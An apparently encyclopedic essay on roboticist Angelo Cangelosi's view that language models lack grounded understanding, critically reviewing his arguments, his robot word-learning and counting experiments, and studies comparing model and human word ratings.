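# Angelo Cangelosi on whether large language models understand meaning

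## What Cangelosi has said about language models

Angelo Cangelosi is a professor of machine learning and robotics at the University of Manchester who builds robots that learn words by seeing things and acting on them. He holds that a machine given only words does not fully understand them, because nothing connects them to the things they refer to. He has applied this view to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only a few times and mostly in passing. Most of what he has said concerns computers and robots in general.

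### Background

A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict text. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the values to make the actual next word slightly more likely. After enough repetitions over a vast body of writing, the network can continue almost any text, and developers train it further on conversations to make a chatbot. In *Language writ large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad lists much the same ingredients and adds that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what ChatGPT does with them.

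Some models learn from more than text, so an objection to one kind may not hold against another. A text-only model learns from writing alone. A vision-language model learns from images and text together, and can describe what a camera sees. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. If someone wants a cup of tea, the first can write out the steps, the second can find the kettle in a photograph, and the third can move a robot's arm towards it. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes an arrangement in which the model sets the turning forces at the robot's joints with no text in between.

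Harnad also asked, in 1990, how a symbol defined only by other symbols can come to be about something in the world. This question, known as the symbol grounding problem, is behind Cangelosi's doubts. Grounding is the connection between a word and what it is about. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the question to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, and to statistical rules as well as logical ones. In The Open University's film *Teaching a robot how to speak* (2018), Cangelosi described the problem using the example of a baby who hears the sounds "dog" and "red" and has to connect the first with meeting an animal and the second with seeing a colour.

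Cangelosi bases his answer on embodied cognition, or grounded cognition, the view that thought and language depend on the body's perception and action. In the abstract of a public lecture, Manchester Lit & Phil's *Cognitive Robotics* (2024), he cites psychological research on how people process language and action, and on the gestures that children and adults use with numbers. In slides from his years at Plymouth University, *Embodiment and Language Acquisition in Humanoid Robots*, he contrasted this view with a "symbolic" one, in which cognition is autonomous and does not depend on any particular sense. On the symbolic side he listed the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, but also Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who had derived the similarity of words from the contexts in which they appear in large collections of text. Language models use a much richer form of the same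 evidence, so Cangelosi disagreed with a forerunner of their approach before anyone had built a chatbot on it.

Cangelosi favours developmental robotics as a method for giving machines what text leaves out. Engineers build robots that acquire skills in stages based on those psychologists observe in children, according to a report of one of his lectures by the engineering institution IET (2016). A child first says single words, then combines a word with a gesture, and only later joins two words, and a developmental roboticist has the robot learn in the same order. Language models do not learn this way. Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, point out that even models with access to images often learn from huge datasets in random order, with no progression from simple concepts to complex ones.

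Cangelosi has spent much of his career on this programme. At Plymouth he was professor of artificial intelligence and cognition and a founding director of the Centre for Robotics and Neural Systems, according to a biography from UKM, a Malaysian university. At Manchester he founded and co-directs the Centre for Robotics and AI, and his university profile lists language grounding among his research interests, along with neural networks and trust between people and robots. His book *Developmental Robotics: From Babies to Robots* came out in 2015, and *Cognitive Robotics*, which he edited with the roboticist Minoru Asada, followed in 2022. In 2023 the European Research Council selected eTALK, his project on teaching robots abstract words, for an advanced grant, and the UK funds the project.

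### Statements about machines in general

In the 2018 film, Cangelosi compared Pepper, a humanoid robot sold with speech already installed, to the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. He said programmers had supplied long lists of words and a complex set of grammars, and the result could talk without referring to any meaning: "It just can babble." He was criticizing a design in which people write the vocabulary and rules in advance. Language models instead learn regularities from text, and he does not comment on them in the film.

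He also predicted that machines would not reach human-level language abilities in the medium term, and perhaps not in his lifetime, because the task was too complex. For written conversation, this prediction now looks wrong, since within about five years chatbots could converse fluently on almost any subject. However, he was speaking about robots that learn to name objects in front of them. If he meant language grounded in perception and action, the fluency of chatbots does not show whether he was right.

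Cangelosi's bluntest wording is in his 2022 lecture slides, *Language, Trust and Theory of Mind*. He wrote that programmers can easily get computers and robots to memorise a dictionary, but that the machines "cannot understand the language they use". His example is Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to rearrange what the user had typed. He then presented a circle of dictionary definitions and the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers in Chinese by following a rule book. After these, he repeated the claim about robots only, writing that they "cannot fully understand" the language.

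Cangelosi used both wordings, with and without "fully", in his 2020 slides, *Language Learning, Trust and Theory of Mind*, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He therefore did not add the word as a concession to the progress of chatbots, and one adverb is not enough to support a theory of partial understanding.

It is harder to say whether the slides apply to language models at all. A memorised dictionary is a fixed list, whereas a language model learns how words are used across an enormous number of sentences and can combine them in new ways. Extending the verdict from the dictionary to language models requires a further premise, that relations among words, however many and subtle, never amount to a connection with the world. Cangelosi's general argument about grounding commits him to something close to this premise, but he did not spell out how it applies to language models on either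 set of slides.

The University of Manchester's announcement of the eTALK award, *Manchester experts to help robots better understand human emotions*, is again about robots. According to the announcement, "smart machines" understand only about a third of the meaning of human language. The university quotes Cangelosi asking how people can have meaningful interaction with robots "if they cannot understand most of the words we ..."

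### Statements about language models by name

Cangelosi refers to language models by name in three places in the public record of his talks, interviews and papers: an answer on a 2022 podcast, a 2023 article with four co-authors, and a phrase in the abstract of a 2024 lecture. The podcast answer is the only one in which he speaks for himself in response to a question about a particular family of models.

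Cangelosi discussed machine understanding in *The Psychology of Trust*, an episode of the Living With AI Podcast, on 27 May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. The host, Sean Riley, asked whether a system could acquire a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, if given enough data. "Yes but not the right way", Cangelosi replied. He thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could discover regularities related to theory of mind and trust, but that a robot would have to go beyond "just the statistics and data" to really understand the concept. He suggested starting with the abilities that people rely on, such as reading someone's intentions from their gaze and behaviour.

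Later Riley brought up GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, and asked whether there was a parallel with learning in small steps. Cangelosi described GPT as an approach in which more data is always better. He granted that it finds "nice regularity" and can generalise to analogies and stories, but objected that a physical robot cannot begin there. He said the robot first has to learn simple actions and basic properties of the world, such as colour, shape and weight, which is already hard enough.

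Cangelosi's podcast remarks are milder than his slides. He told Riley that GPT is the wrong place to start if one wants a robot that understands, not that GPT understands nothing. He used stronger language about Alexa, which he said has "no understanding of the words just dialogue". A robot with grounded words, by contrast, would respond to a request for tea by making a cup of tea. One can infer that he would have judged GPT the same way as Alexa, since it too had dialogue but could not make tea, though he did not say so on the podcast.

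He also acknowledged a weakness in his own programme. He said experiments had shown that robots can learn language in child-like stages, but nobody had yet shown that a robot that starts small can reach the range of Alexa while understanding what it talks about. He did not want to dismiss data, and spoke of going beyond large datasets or working "in parallel" with them, for instance by adding methods that let a machine learn from a single example. His concession about range matters more now than it did in 2022, because language models have since extended the range of machine conversation far beyond Alexa's.

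*Developing ChatGPT's Theory of Mind* (Marchetti, Di Dio and colleagues, 2023), published a year later on 30 May 2023, is the fullest treatment of a language model that Cangelosi has co-authored. He is the third of five authors, and the other four work in psychology at the Università Cattolica in Milan. They gave ChatGPT some of the tests that psychologists use with children. In the best known, Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. ChatGPT passed this test and harder versions about what one person believes about another person's belief. It also coped with a story in which a character accidentally gives away a surprise party.

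ChatGPT began to make mistakes when Cangelosi and his colleagues varied the language and wording. In Italian, it added that Sally at first accuses Anne of taking the marble, although the story gives no reason for suspicion. When they asked how it thought a three-year-old would answer, it credited the child with an understanding of false belief that children of that age usually lack, and gave a faulty reason. It answered correctly when told to pretend to be three, and again when told to pretend to be four, but the second time its justification undercut the answer. They borrowed the term "camouflage" from autism research to describe behaviour that resembles a theory of mind on the surface without the same thing underneath.

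To explain ChatGPT's weakness, Marchetti and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a child who learns about minds from texts alone. Real children hear stories from another person, and they often look at pictures that link the words to states of the world. ChatGPT had only the words, so they conclude that it "cannot develop a sensorimotor grounded representation of its knowledge", meaning one based on what a body learns by sensing and moving. On their account, ChatGPT can therefore check its statements only against more language. They nevertheless write that the system "already works admirably in certain respects", and they expect that adding sensory modules to the linguistic one would greatly reduce the gap between its theory of mind and ours.

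That remedy implies that the fault lies in what the model has had to learn from, and that better inputs could fix much of it. It is less clear what those inputs would have to be. The article calls for "sensory modules of various types" but doesn't mention a body that acts, so a vision-language model might partly meet that demand, while Cangelosi's answer on the podcast points to a robot. The article also describes ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, before OpenAI enabled it to take in images and speech.

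The tests are weak evidence for the claim about grounding. They show that ChatGPT's answers depended on phrasing, which is a real defect in a system that might talk to patients or pupils, but they do not show that missing senses caused it. The paper does not compare ChatGPT with a model that has vision, gives no count of trials, and notes that people's answers to such questions also shift with the wording. Nothing in the transcripts would force a reader who doubts that a mind needs a body to change their view. The case for grounding rests on the theoretical argument, which Cangelosi held long before ChatGPT existed.

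Since then he has kept the subject among his lecture topics, but has said little about it in the published announcements. For his lecture in Manchester on 29 October 2024, he promised to discuss "the limits of current big-data large language models" and whether machines understand language. The phrase confirms that he sees limits but doesn't specify them. The abstract shares whole passages with the one for *Developmental robotics*, a lecture at Hamburg from his Plymouth years, where the corresponding topic was the symbol grounding problem. He had evidently come to think that this problem applies to language models.

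He lectured under the same title in Singapore on 19 December 2025. The host's summary (ResWORK, 2025) covers children's language learning and experiments with robots. On 30 June 2026 the robotics site Robohub listed a video of an invited lecture, *Developmental Robotics for Language Grounding*. Neither the summary nor the listing mentions language models.

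## His argument that words alone are not enough

Cangelosi gives most of the steps of his argument on his slides and in a 2018 review article. In this reconstruction, steps marked "his" are ones he states, and steps marked "added" are ones required for the argument to apply to text-only models.

1. A dictionary defines words only by other words, and the definitions eventually go round in circles. (His.)
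2. Someone who follows rules for handling words can give correct answers without knowing what the words mean. (His, after the philosopher John Searle.)
3. To understand a word fully, a speaker or machine must connect it with what it is about. (His, after Harnad.)
4. Children make this connection by using their bodies and reading other people's intentions. (His.)
5. A text-only model learns only how words relate to other words, and such relations never amount to a connection with the world, however many there are. (Added.)
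6. Therefore a text-only model does not fully understand the words it uses. (Added. His own conclusion concerns computers and robots that have memorised a dictionary.)

The premise about children describes how one kind of learner makes the connection. It therefore supports his remedy, a robot that learns in a similar way, but it does not help to establish the conclusion.

### The dictionary and the room

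Cangelosi shows how dictionary definitions can be circular with a set of entries from Webster's that the researcher Deb Roy used in 2005. They define "push" as pressing forcefully against something to move it, "force" as energy or strength, "strength" as the power to resist force, and "energy" as strength of force. A reader who knew none of these words could follow the entries forever without finding out what pushing is, whereas anyone who has pushed a door needs only the first one.

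This step is sound, but it shows only that some words must be grounded in experience, not all of them. Chicoisne, Gargouri and colleagues (2008), a group that includes Harnad, argue that definitions cannot go "all the way down" and that experience has to ground certain words. Cangelosi agrees, and has built robots that learn this way. In *A Review of Abstract Concept Learning in Embodied Agents and Robots*, Cangelosi and Stramandinoli (2018) use the term "grounding transfer" for learning new words from grounded ones. A learner who already knows horses and horns can pick up "unicorn" from the definition "horse with horn", though nobody has ever seen one. On his account, then, a learner can get a great many words from other words, but a text-only model has no grounded words to start from.

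Cangelosi's second step is Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese writes answers in it by matching the shapes of the characters against a rule book. His answers are good enough to convince a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Cangelosi rewrote the Chinese Room in Sicilian and called it "Angelo's Room". A person who knows no Sicilian is asked "quanti anni havi la picciotta?" and finds the matching line in a rule book, which gives the answer's form as "la X havi A anni". The person then looks up "picciotta" in a small dictionary, finds "setti anni" and writes "la picciotta havi setti anni". The answer is correct, but the person doesn't know it means the girl is seven. Asked "soccu voli manciari la picciotta?", the person likewise answers "la picciotta voli manciari hovu" without knowing it means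 the girl wants to eat an egg.

In an older set of slides, Cangelosi follows the Sicilian exercise with an English key, in which "picciotta" is a girl, "haddina" a chicken and "simenza" seeds. With the key, the answers make sense. Although the key is also just a list of words, it works because English speakers have already encountered girls and chickens. The exercise therefore illustrates grounding transfer as well as the lack of grounding.

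Searle's critics say, in what is called the systems reply, that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the dictionary, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. In his 1980 article, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle replied that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The person would then be the whole system and still would not understand. Philosophers still disagree about whether this defeats the systems reply. Cangelosi's room has three rules and six dictionary entries, and hardly anyone would credit the whole room with understanding. Its small size also makes it a poor guide to a system with billions of adjustable values.

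Searle's argument is also a problem for Cangelosi's remedy, because Searle applied it to robots too. He imagined that some of the symbols entering the room came from a television camera and that some of those leaving it moved a robot's arms. The man inside would still be matching shapes by rule. In one experiment that Cangelosi and Stramandinoli review, software turned the robot's view of each toy into a four-by-four grid of binary values, which someone could hand to the man in the room.

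Cangelosi and Stramandinoli cite Searle and Harnad together as objecting to symbols that have no connection with their referents. But if Searle is right, a camera and arms would not help a machine understand, at least when a computer program links them. Harnad's question leaves open the possibility that a robot could understand. Cangelosi can use Searle's Chinese room to show that correct answers are weak evidence of understanding, but he has to rely on Harnad for the claim that perception and action would supply what is missing.

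Cangelosi also contrasts machines with children. His 2022 slides describe children as "slow, but efficient" learners who use their bodies to interact with their surroundings and develop a theory of mind. The difference in efficiency is large. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. This is a good reason to think language models learn differently from children, but it does not show that they cannot reach the same understanding.

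### From dictionaries to language models

The added premise has to carry the argument from a fixed list to a system that learns. Hill and Korhonen (2014), in *Learning Abstract Concept Embeddings from Multi-Modal Data*, describe a simple ancestor of today's models that shows what such learning involves. The program gives each word w a list of numbers, r(w), and gives each word c a second list, k(c), for when it appears as a neighbour. The probability of finding c near w is then

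p(c|w) = exp(k(c)·r(w)) / Σ exp(k(v)·r(w)),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the lists to make the neighbours that actually occur more probable. Words that turn up in similar company, such as "push" and "shove", therefore end up with similar lists.

Every term in the formula stands for a word. Modern language models do far more elaborate calculations, but a text-only model still receives only text. So one part of Cangelosi's argument about dictionaries also applies to such a model, because nothing in its training directly connects "push" with pushing. If full understanding requires such a connection, the model lacks full understanding, and more text will not help.

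A machine that has only words need not be ignorant of what things are like. Four circular definitions would tell it almost nothing about pushing, but it can learn much from the patterns in a vast body of writing by people who have pushed doors, prams and stalled cars. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that language models reproduce even people's ratings of how colours go with adjectives, and ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language.

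Experiments must determine how much a model can learn this way. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) also treats this as an empirical question. It leaves open whether human meaning depends on grounding, and examines whether ungrounded models do demonstrably badly on the concepts where grounding should matter.

### Where "one-third" comes from

The University of Manchester claims in its eTALK announcement that smart machines understand only about a third of the meaning of human language, but it cites no experiment or other source. In the same announcement, Cangelosi says that 72% of the words we use are abstract and that "today's robots can only understand the concrete words". That leaves 28%, which someone may have rounded up to a third.

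He does not say where the 72% comes from either, but the source is probably Hill and Korhonen, who report the same number. They found that 72% of the noun and verb occurrences in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, were of words that people had rated as more abstract than "war".

If this is the source, the "one-third" figure describes English usage, with a cut-off at one particular word, and does not come from testing a machine. Using it to measure understanding assumes that robots understand every concrete word and no abstract ones, and that each occurrence of a word carries an equal share of meaning. Neither assumption is plausible, and the figure should not be applied to language models.

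Hill and Korhonen's experiment is evidence against the idea that machines need senses most for abstract words. They trained a model on Wikipedia and, whenever it came to a word such as "crocodile", inserted an artificial sentence listing things like legs, teeth and scales. They then checked how well the model predicted which words people associate with each other. The extra input helped with concrete nouns, but the benefit shrank as words became more abstract, and for the most abstract words, models trained on language alone did best. The test is small and old, and its "perceptual" input was itself made of words, but the result is hard to reconcile with *Abstract concept learning in cognitive robots*, a 2021 review in which Alessandro Di Nuovo and Cangelosi argue that an artificial agent needs a robotic body for advanced learning of abstract concepts.

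### Comparing models with human ratings

Xu and colleagues began collecting data for a much larger test two months after the Manchester announcement. They used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two big surveys. In one, 829 people rated features that the researchers call non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, how big the thing is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions of five body parts.

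The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained on text alone, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. When asked about sensing and moving, the chatbots kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". They then checked whether a model's answers matched individual people's answers less closely than people's answers matched each other's. The table gives the number of comparisons in which they found no such shortfall.

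| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The trend is clear, but the paper's title overstates it. The two text-only models fell short on every sensory and motor feature, but also on eight of their 14 non-sensorimotor comparisons. GPT-4 did well on several bodily features. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.64 for how exciting a word is, supposedly the easier kind of feature.

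Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features linked to sight, and the strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. The models in each pair differ in other ways, and their developers disclose little about training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the images. If the images did help, that would favor Cangelosi's view that words need support from perception, though learning from pictures is very different from learning through a robot's body.

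The results fit less well with the university's announcement, which gave emotional states, as in "I wish you happiness", as an example of the abstract language that robots could not understand. GPT-4, without a robot body, predicted people's ratings of how pleasant and exciting words are about as well as one person's ratings predict another's. Text seems to supply much of what the university said machines lacked. It seems to be weakest on touch, taste and movement, which ground the concrete words that robots supposedly understood already.

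This evidence is limited because Xu and colleagues compared types of features rather than types of words. They had models rate the smell of "justice" as well as the pleasantness of "flower". Overall, the models did not do clearly better or worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. The study also did not test numbers or social relationships, the other examples in the announcement. Cangelosi could also reply that rating happiness as pleasant is not the same as understanding what someone means when they wish you happiness.

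### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later studies make the ratings look less informative about grounding. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensorimotor ratings. Across 1,572 English concepts, the match between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had not simply memorised answers for English words.

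The extra training did not give the model a body or a new sense. The model learned from numbers supplied by people who have bodies, which is second-hand experience at best, so Cangelosi would have no reason to call the result grounded. But that means a low score before the extra training is not good evidence that grounding was missing. GPT-4o-mini also complicates the argument about images, because it accepts pictures, yet before the extra training its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with human ratings.

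In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on abstract words, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the models to rate 751 nouns on features such as emotion, touch and social content. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study, and sorted the answers into types. People often mentioned feelings and states of mind. The models mentioned these much less and gave more words that are merely associated with the noun. No model scored above 0.37 when compared with people, while groups of people scored about 0.97 when compared with each other. Larger models were not reliably better.

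This is the best evidence here for Cangelosi's concern with abstract words, because it shows a difference in what comes up unprompted and not just in what a model can report when asked. The difference may partly reflect habit, since developers train chatbots to give tidy, informative answers, such as lists of related terms. The frontier models in the study still show the gap even though they also accept images. Chlapanis and colleagues did not test a model that had learned through a robot, so it remains unclear whether having a body would close the gap.

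## His robots and the attempt to connect words with a body

Cangelosi's group has tried to connect words with a body by teaching a robot words from the start, while it looks at things and moves, and by giving a robot a language model that others had already trained. Cangelosi himself has proposed teaching from the start, on the 2022 podcast and in his plans for eTALK. The idea of adding senses to a trained language model comes from papers he co-wrote, such as the article on ChatGPT's theory of mind.

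### Learning a word through posture

A child who hears a new word has to work out which of the things nearby the speaker means. In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (2015), Morse, Benitez, Cangelosi and colleagues used iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, to test whether posture helps. They showed it one object on its left and another on its right, twice each, so it had to turn a different way for each. They then removed both objects, drew the robot's attention to the place where the first had been, and said "modi". Later they put the two objects together somewhere new and said the word again. iCub chose the correct object in 71% of tests, compared with 50% for guessing.

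The robot's program had three sets of artificial neurons: one for words, one for how objects looked, and one for posture (the joint angles of the eyes, head and torso). The word neurons had no direct connection to the object neurons. Hearing "modi" activated the neurons for the posture in which the robot had first heard the word, which in turn activated the neurons for the object it had seen in that posture. In his 2022 slides, Cangelosi calls this idea the "body as cognitive hub".

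When the researchers swapped the objects' sides for some of the showings, the robot chose correctly only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. It also did no better than chance when it sat down to hear the word and stood for everything else. The robot failed in both cases because its program could link a word with an object only through posture. The results therefore show that a learner can use posture to make this link, but not that it needs to.

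The evidence from children is more telling. Sixteen-month-old toddlers did versions of the same tasks. They too linked the name with the object when their posture was consistent, even though they couldn't see the object when they heard its name.

The robot uses its posture to link the word to the object, but "modi" does not come to mean "turn left", and the robot can still pick out the object in a new place. It learns only what a modi looks like. A vision-language model gets this kind of pairing ready-made from pictures that people have already captioned. Posture may therefore help to explain how a toddler learns what a word refers to, but a machine might learn it in some other way.

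### Abstract words and numbers

Cangelosi's €2.5 million project, eTALK, extends this work to words that don't name anything a person can turn towards or reach for. It covers abstract words, such as those for feelings and relationships; number words, such as "seven"; and function words, such as "some" and "many", which have a grammatical role. According to the University of Manchester, the team will then test its robots as tutors for children and companions for older people.

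The project builds on earlier robots. Cangelosi's slides list one that counted on its fingers and one that learned the words "use" and "make". Another practised pointing and reciting number words separately before combining them to count.

*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (April 2026) reports the most detailed result so far from Cangelosi's work on number. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi programmed a robot arm with a camera on its wrist to visit between one and ten coloured balls in turn. At each ball they recorded an image and the positions of the arm's joints. They collected 1,188 of these sequences and used them to train a neural network to count the balls. Software found the balls and moved the camera to each one, so the network did not control the arm or have to decide what to count next.

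At each step the network receives the image and the angles of two joints. It has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. After the last ball it chooses a number from one to ten, and at every step it also predicts the joint angles. Training reduces a combined error:

L = L_count + λ · L_motor

L_count is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct number, so it is close to zero when the network is confident and right. L_motor is the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded joint angles. λ sets the weight given to L_motor, and with λ = 0 the network would learn from the counting error alone.

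The researchers compared this network with two that received only images. One used the final image of each sequence, and the other averaged what it extracted from all the images. They trained each design with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct counts on sequences not used in training.

| Network | Pretrained | 10% of data | 50% of data | All data |
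|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and joint angles | Yes | 96.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Same, movements scrambled | Yes | 96.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Final image only | Yes | 60.6 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| Average of all images | Yes | 61.0 | 81.8 | 91.9 |
| Images and joint angles | No | 90.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Same, movements scrambled | No | 90.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Final image only | No | 75.4 | 94.7 | 97.6 |
| Average of all images | No | 77.9 | 94.8 | 96.3 |

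In their abstract, Shangguan and colleagues compare 96.8% for a network with joint angles to 60.6% for one without, both trained on 10% of the data, which is only 94 sequences. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, because pretraining helped the network with joint angles and harmed the ones without. The best vision-only network trained on that amount of data reached 77.9%. With all the data, a single picture was enough to reach 97.6%, so the more complex setup helped mainly when examples were scarce.

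### What the scrambled movements show

In the most important control, the researchers shuffled the movement data among the training examples, so that a picture of one scene went with the arm positions from another. The network became worse at predicting movement but counted just as well. Alessandro Di Nuovo and James McClelland had similarly reported in 2019 that a child-like robot benefited from finger signals that did not match what it saw.

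Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the body acts as a "structural prior" rather than a source of information. They mean that having to predict movements, whatever they are, pushes the network towards solutions that happen to suit counting. This is an odd result for a programme built on the idea that bodily experience gives words their content. If the arm's movements can come from the wrong scene without affecting counting, then what the network learned about "seven" does not include what it is like to reach for seven things. The body would be a training aid, and an engineer might find another that works as well without a robot.

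How much this shows depends on what the researchers shuffled, which they describe in different ways. In their results, they say they shuffled the joint position "labels", the answers against which they mark the network's movement predictions. If so, the network may still have received the true joint angles as input and could have used them to count, and the control would show only that it doesn't need to predict movement accurately. In their methods, they say they shuffled "motor sequences", which suggests that the input was wrong too. Only this version would show that the network could do without true information from the arm. Elsewhere in the methods, they distinguish the same models by whether λ was 0 or 1, which would be a different experiment. They have released their code, which should settle the matter.

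Another, simpler explanation is that the network with joint angles counted steps, which has little to do with joints. It goes through a sequence one step at a time with a memory, and a sequence with seven balls has seven steps, so it could get the answer without looking at the balls or using the arm's position. Neither vision-only network could do this, since one saw a single image and the other took an average, which removes the length of the sequence. Step counting would explain why scrambling made no difference, and it would fit the finding that the pattern of activity inside the network rotated by about 31 degrees for each extra ball. A network with the same memory but no joint angles would test this explanation, but the researchers did not report one.

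Cangelosi could answer that the steps come from a body. The arm looked at each ball exactly once, and children point at objects for much the same reason, to match each number word to one object. This is a fair defence of pointing as a way to learn, but it supports only the need for an orderly sequence of looks. A camera on a rail could also provide that sequence, and here the engineers supplied the order.

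The developmental findings are also mixed. The network mastered sequences with one ball, then two, then three, much as children do, and it did so even when the researchers presented large numbers first. But their data contained 405 sequences with one ball and only 40 with ten, and they acknowledge that this may confound the comparison with children. Training in random order worked best. With pretraining and 10% of the data, the network scored 96.8% this way and 94.7% when examples went from easy to hard. This conflicts with the view that machines should start with simple material, at least for a task this small.

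The study did not test a language model. Its network can give only ten answers and has no other vocabulary, so the results show something about counting but very little about how a number word fits into a language. They cannot show whether a text-only model lacks something when it uses the word "seven".

### Attaching a language model to a robot

Cangelosi's group has also used ready-made models to describe what a robot sees. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025), a robot arm photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic ones from above, and eight vision-language models described them. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL, scored 1.43 for agreement with human descriptions on the real tools and 0.60 on the plastic ones. Another model described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and a third mistook a plastic bolt for a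 firearm.

The researchers attribute the drop to unfamiliar colours and materials. But six of the ten plastic objects were nuts and bolts, and none of the real ones were, so some of the drop may come from small, ambiguous shapes rather than the plastic.

*More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026) tests whether a robot can describe objects better by looking at them from several sides. The robot's arm photographed each object from many angles, a vision-language model described each view, and GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, merged the descriptions into one. With real tools this could add useful detail, such as by changing "red and yellow pliers" to "insulated combination pliers". With the 3D-printed objects, the merged description was often worse than the description from a single view from above. For example, GPT-4.1 merged the descriptions of a wing nut into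 "black three-blade boat propeller".

Choosing one good view worked better than merging all the views. Qwen described up to 70% of the real objects better from its best view than from above, correctly changing "metal tongs" to "metal tweezers" in one case. However, the researchers picked the best view by scoring the descriptions against the right answer, which a robot at work would not have.

They conclude that merging "lacks the grounding necessary to reject consistent but incorrect visual evidence". In his robot experiments, this is the closest Cangelosi comes to blaming a language model's mistake on a lack of grounding. GPT-4.1 can accept images, but in the merging step it received only captions, like a person trying to identify an object from other people's descriptions. If most of those descriptions were wrong in the same way, a person would probably be misled too.

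The robot's body did little to help, because the arm moved the camera but never touched the object. Picking up the wing nut would have revealed how small and light it was, and the robot could have tried it on a bolt. This is a reasonable argument for Cangelosi's view, but the group has not yet run that experiment, and the existing study shows that looking at an object more does not correct bad descriptions of it.

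### Vision-language-action models in late 2026

Much of the robotics industry has meanwhile taken the language-first approach on a far larger scale. Its vision-language-action models learn to move from recordings of robots at work, as Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The earliest of these models, Google's RT-2, came out in 2023 and treated movements as a kind of text. The engineers divided each range of motion into numbered intervals, and the model produced the numbers as it would words. Many newer models have a separate module that generates a short sequence of smooth movements at a time.

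One of these robots, running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, cleaned homes that were not in its training data. π0.5's successor learned partly from its own attempts to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Google DeepMind released a new model for robots on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type.

A robot that makes espresso comes close to the tea-making robot Cangelosi described on the podcast. Its makers began with a model trained on web text and images, which is roughly the starting point he thought could not work for a physical robot. His objection now looks wrong as engineering advice, because robots built this way are far ahead of those that learn the word "modi" or count to ten.

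The evidence better supports his claim that words alone are not enough. All of these robots also learn from images and from thousands of hours of movement, much of it recorded while people steered the robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence's researchers removed parts of π0.5's training data to see what mattered, and found that data from other robots and places was important for working in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

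Vision-language-action models are also meant to tie words to seeing and acting, but they learn in the opposite order from the one Cangelosi describes. In his account, a child learns what a cup is by handling cups and hears the word along the way. A vision-language-action model learns the word from millions of sentences and pictures before it controls an arm. Kadam and Parsa report that adding an untrained movement module can damage what the model has already learned about language and images, so one method blocks the module's errors from changing the rest of the network. The rest of the network still learns from a simplified record of the movements.

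Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to a scene. The tasks mostly involve handling objects and navigating, so success at them is little evidence of success with the feelings, numbers and function words that eTALK is meant to address.

In the past few months, general-purpose models that were not built for robots have begun to compete with specialised ones. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five attempts. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which such models control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times and can take only the notes and code it has written into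 new rooms. It therefore keeps only text from its experience of a body, which is very far from Cangelosi's picture of learning.

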